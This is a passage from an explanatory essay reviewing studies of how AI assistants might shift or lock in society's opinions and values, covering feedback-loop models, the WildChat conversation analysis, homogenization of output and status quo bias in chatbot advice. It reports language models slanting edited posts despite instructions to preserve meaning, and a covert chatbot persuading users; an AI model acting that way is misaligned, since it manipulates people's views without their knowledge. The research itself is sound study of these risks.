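Contact can make a shift larger, however. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* models a social network in which an AI edits what people post. Its experiments with nine language models found that they tended to nudge posts in favor of gun control and against atheism, even with instructions to preserve the meaning. In the network model, people weigh their original opinion against the edited opinions of their neighbors. If everyone gives their original opinion a weight *s* and each edit adds a bias *b*, the average opinion eventually shifts by

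b(1 − s)/s

With s = 0.2 and b = 0.01, the shift is 0.04, four times the bias in a single post. The AI keeps editing opinions that its earlier edits have already shifted, so the bias accumulates until people's attachment to their original views balances it. With s = 0.5 the bias is not amplified, so the size of the shift depends heavily on how stubborn people are.

All of these results depend on successive models keeping the same default for decades. They might, if companies keep training them on similar text and ratings. But even a small change to a model's instructions can shift its default. The same paper found that the "Explain this post" feature on X, which runs on Grok, supported pro-life posts about abortion more often than pro-choice ones, and traced this to a single guideline in its instructions.

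### Assistants that learn from their users

Defaults might also persist because each new model learns from people whom earlier models have influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could lead a population to settle on false beliefs. A user tells an assistant what they think, and the assistant adds this to what it has learned from everyone else. When the user asks again, they take the answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own view. They become more confident, and the assistant then learns from that added confidence.

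In the mathematical version, *n* people and one assistant try to estimate an unknown number. The assistant discounts each person's stated confidence by a factor *t*₁, and people discount the assistant's by a factor *t*₂. If

n × t₁ × t₂ > 1

the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Below this threshold, it finds the right one. With 100 people, it is enough for both factors to be slightly above 0.1.

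Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but they add that trust tends to shrink as a group grows. For example, if the assistant gave all 100 people together only as much weight as one person, *t*₁ would be 0.01 and *t*₂ would have to exceed 1, meaning that people would have to trust the assistant more than themselves. The model is also about facts rather than values. People can't be wrong in the same sense about whether tradition matters more than achievement, although a group could still become more uniform and more certain.

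The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, an OpenAI model, each playing a person with an opinion from a Reddit debate. In each round, another copy read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people revised their views according to how much trust the researchers had assigned them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion on whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

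These simulations are weak evidence about real people. The simulated people had no friends, learned nothing new about the topic, and had to consult the authority under their instructions. If they had only moved toward the average opinion, a balanced group would have ended in the middle, so the extreme final opinions probably reflect how the language model summarizes and revises opinions.

### New versions and narrower conversations

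Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in real use. They analyzed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a record of how 167,062 people used ChatGPT's models through a website over about a year. Software extracted the concepts in people's messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped under general ones. The researchers measured diversity by the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts, on a scale from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

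If the loop exists, diversity should start falling, or fall faster, when a new version trained on more recent human data replaces an old one. The researchers looked for a sudden change in trend because most other influences on what people write about change gradually. The website switched versions three times in the period with usable data, once for GPT-4 and twice for GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward at all three switches.

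Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of six measures showed a significant downturn. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures declined after version changes once the researchers adjusted for who the users were and other factors, but only two declines were significant.

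There are several reasons not to conclude that the loop caused the downturns:

- A new version may suit different tasks or answer in a way that prompts different follow-up questions. Either could narrow the conversations without the model having learned anything from earlier users.
- Some other event may have coincided with a switch. With only three dates, one or two coincidences could account for much of the pattern.
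- OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations. The researchers assume that they resemble the ones it did use.
- The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated requests. Putting them back strengthened the results, which suggests that software using the site can produce the same pattern as people whose interests are narrowing.
- The concepts in people's messages are not their values. Somebody who asks ChatGPT about one lawsuit for a month has not lost their views on religion.

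Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain what caused the drops. They suggest a randomized experiment with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, and note that AI companies could run larger tests on their own users.

### Users who opt out

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) presents another model, in which people's preferences stay fixed but their work can change. Users can accept an AI's default output, spend effort explaining what they want, or do the task themselves. People with common preferences accept the default because it is close enough to what they want. People with less common preferences explain more, and those with the most unusual preferences do the task themselves.

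A simpler version of the model, in which users cannot explain what they want, shows which users give up most. Suppose that accepting an output at distance *x* from what a user wants lowers the user's utility by *x*², and that working alone lowers it by 4. Everyone less than 2 away from the default accepts it. A user 1.9 away gives up almost all of what made their work distinctive, while a user 2.1 away works alone and gives up none of it. In the full model, too, the users whose work ends up furthest from their preferences are those between the most typical and the most unusual.

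If the next AI learns from this narrower output, users find it harder to move away from its default, and the output narrows again. Castro and colleagues call this a "death spiral". When everybody has to use the AI, the outcome depends on the users with the most unusual preferences. If preferences vary only within fixed limits, all output eventually becomes identical. If there is no limit to how unusual preferences can be, output never becomes completely identical in a finite time, though it can come ever closer.

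The spiral stops when people can opt out of using the AI. As the AI's output becomes more uniform, more people with unusual preferences stop using it, and their unaided work brings variety back into the training data. In the simulations, diversity falls and recovers in cycles. These users play a similar role to the minority parents in Bisin and Verdier's model. Filtering unusual views out of training data would remove the contributions that sustain variety. Making assistants easier to customize would help preserve it.

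The model also predicts that a bias in the AI will affect people's work even if they try to correct it. But people's preferences are fixed in the model, so it predicts that their work will converge, not their values. For values to converge too, people would have to come to believe what they write with an assistant. The autocomplete experiments found this effect for opinions on single issues over short periods.

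### Chatbots and the status quo

Models of lock-in assume that assistants keep people's values close to those of the past. There is some direct evidence that chatbots favor what already exists. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović asked chatbots whether to go ahead with a policy. The chatbots said yes 70 percent of the time when the policy was already in place and 34 percent of the time when it was new, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

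ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) compared chatbots' advice on proposed and existing policies with the same trade-offs. In one example, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent, collecting 28,800 answers from six chatbots. Only 6.2 percent of the variation in answers came from differences between chatbots, so switching chatbots would have made little difference.

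Advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear sign of the bias. Chatbots were more likely to recommend an electric car to users in countries where electric cars were popular, but they still recommended them less often than people there bought them.

Earlier studies found a similar bias. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated a classic experiment on dividing a safety budget and found considerable status quo bias in all the models it tested, though less in GPT-4o. People have the same bias, but an assistant could be more cautious than its users. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. The models' answers also depended on whether a question was framed as "yes" or "no". That may explain part of the Waterloo result, since a chatbot that tended to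 say no would reject both introducing a policy and repealing it.

This bias differs from a fixed default because it favors whatever the user describes as already in place. If a government adopted the pause for wind turbines, the same chatbots would start to favor keeping it. So at most, the bias would slow change in any direction. It would do that only if people followed the advice, and the study did not test whether they do.

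### Assumed and measured strengths

In the shared-default example, the assistant's pull is half as strong as the pull of experience. In the standard settings of Tomašev and colleagues' simulations, it is twice as strong as the pull of either experience or friends (0.1 compared with 0.05 for each). The researchers chose these settings to explore the model, not to match data.

Experiments allow a rough comparison. Adults tend to return to a settled baseline, as Kiley and Vaisey found, and the lag model leaves this out. Let *b* be the strength of that return. If the baseline matches a person's circumstances, an assistant with a fixed default takes the person a fraction

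a/(a + w + b)

of the way to its position. The speed at which persuasion fades gives an estimate of *w* and *b* together. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40 percent of the effect remained after a month. If it faded at a constant rate, w + b is about 0.9 a month.

In the eight-week experiment, a covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. If its position was one standard deviation from the average user's, *a* was about 0.04 per month. The fraction is then 0.04 ÷ 0.94, or about 4 percent, compared with a third in the illustrative example. The shift would level off at around 0.04 standard deviations, however many years people used the chatbot. If nothing faded, the same push would add up to about 0.4 standard deviations in the first year.

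The estimate of 4 percent could be too high, because that chatbot was trying to persuade people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found no detectable effect from conversations that only gave information, and the change that Rahman and colleagues measured soon faded. The estimate could also be too low, because default values may come up in many more conversations than a single policy does. A single follow-up after a month can't show whether an effect keeps fading or partly fades and then lasts. If part of each effect is permanent, those parts would add up with continued use.

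The estimate also comes from adults, and young people may have a weaker baseline to return to. If their opinions returned to baseline at a tenth of the adult rate, the same assistant would move them about 30 percent of the way to its position, close to the illustrative example, instead of 4 percent. Repeated surveys of teenagers over several months could measure how fast their opinions return.
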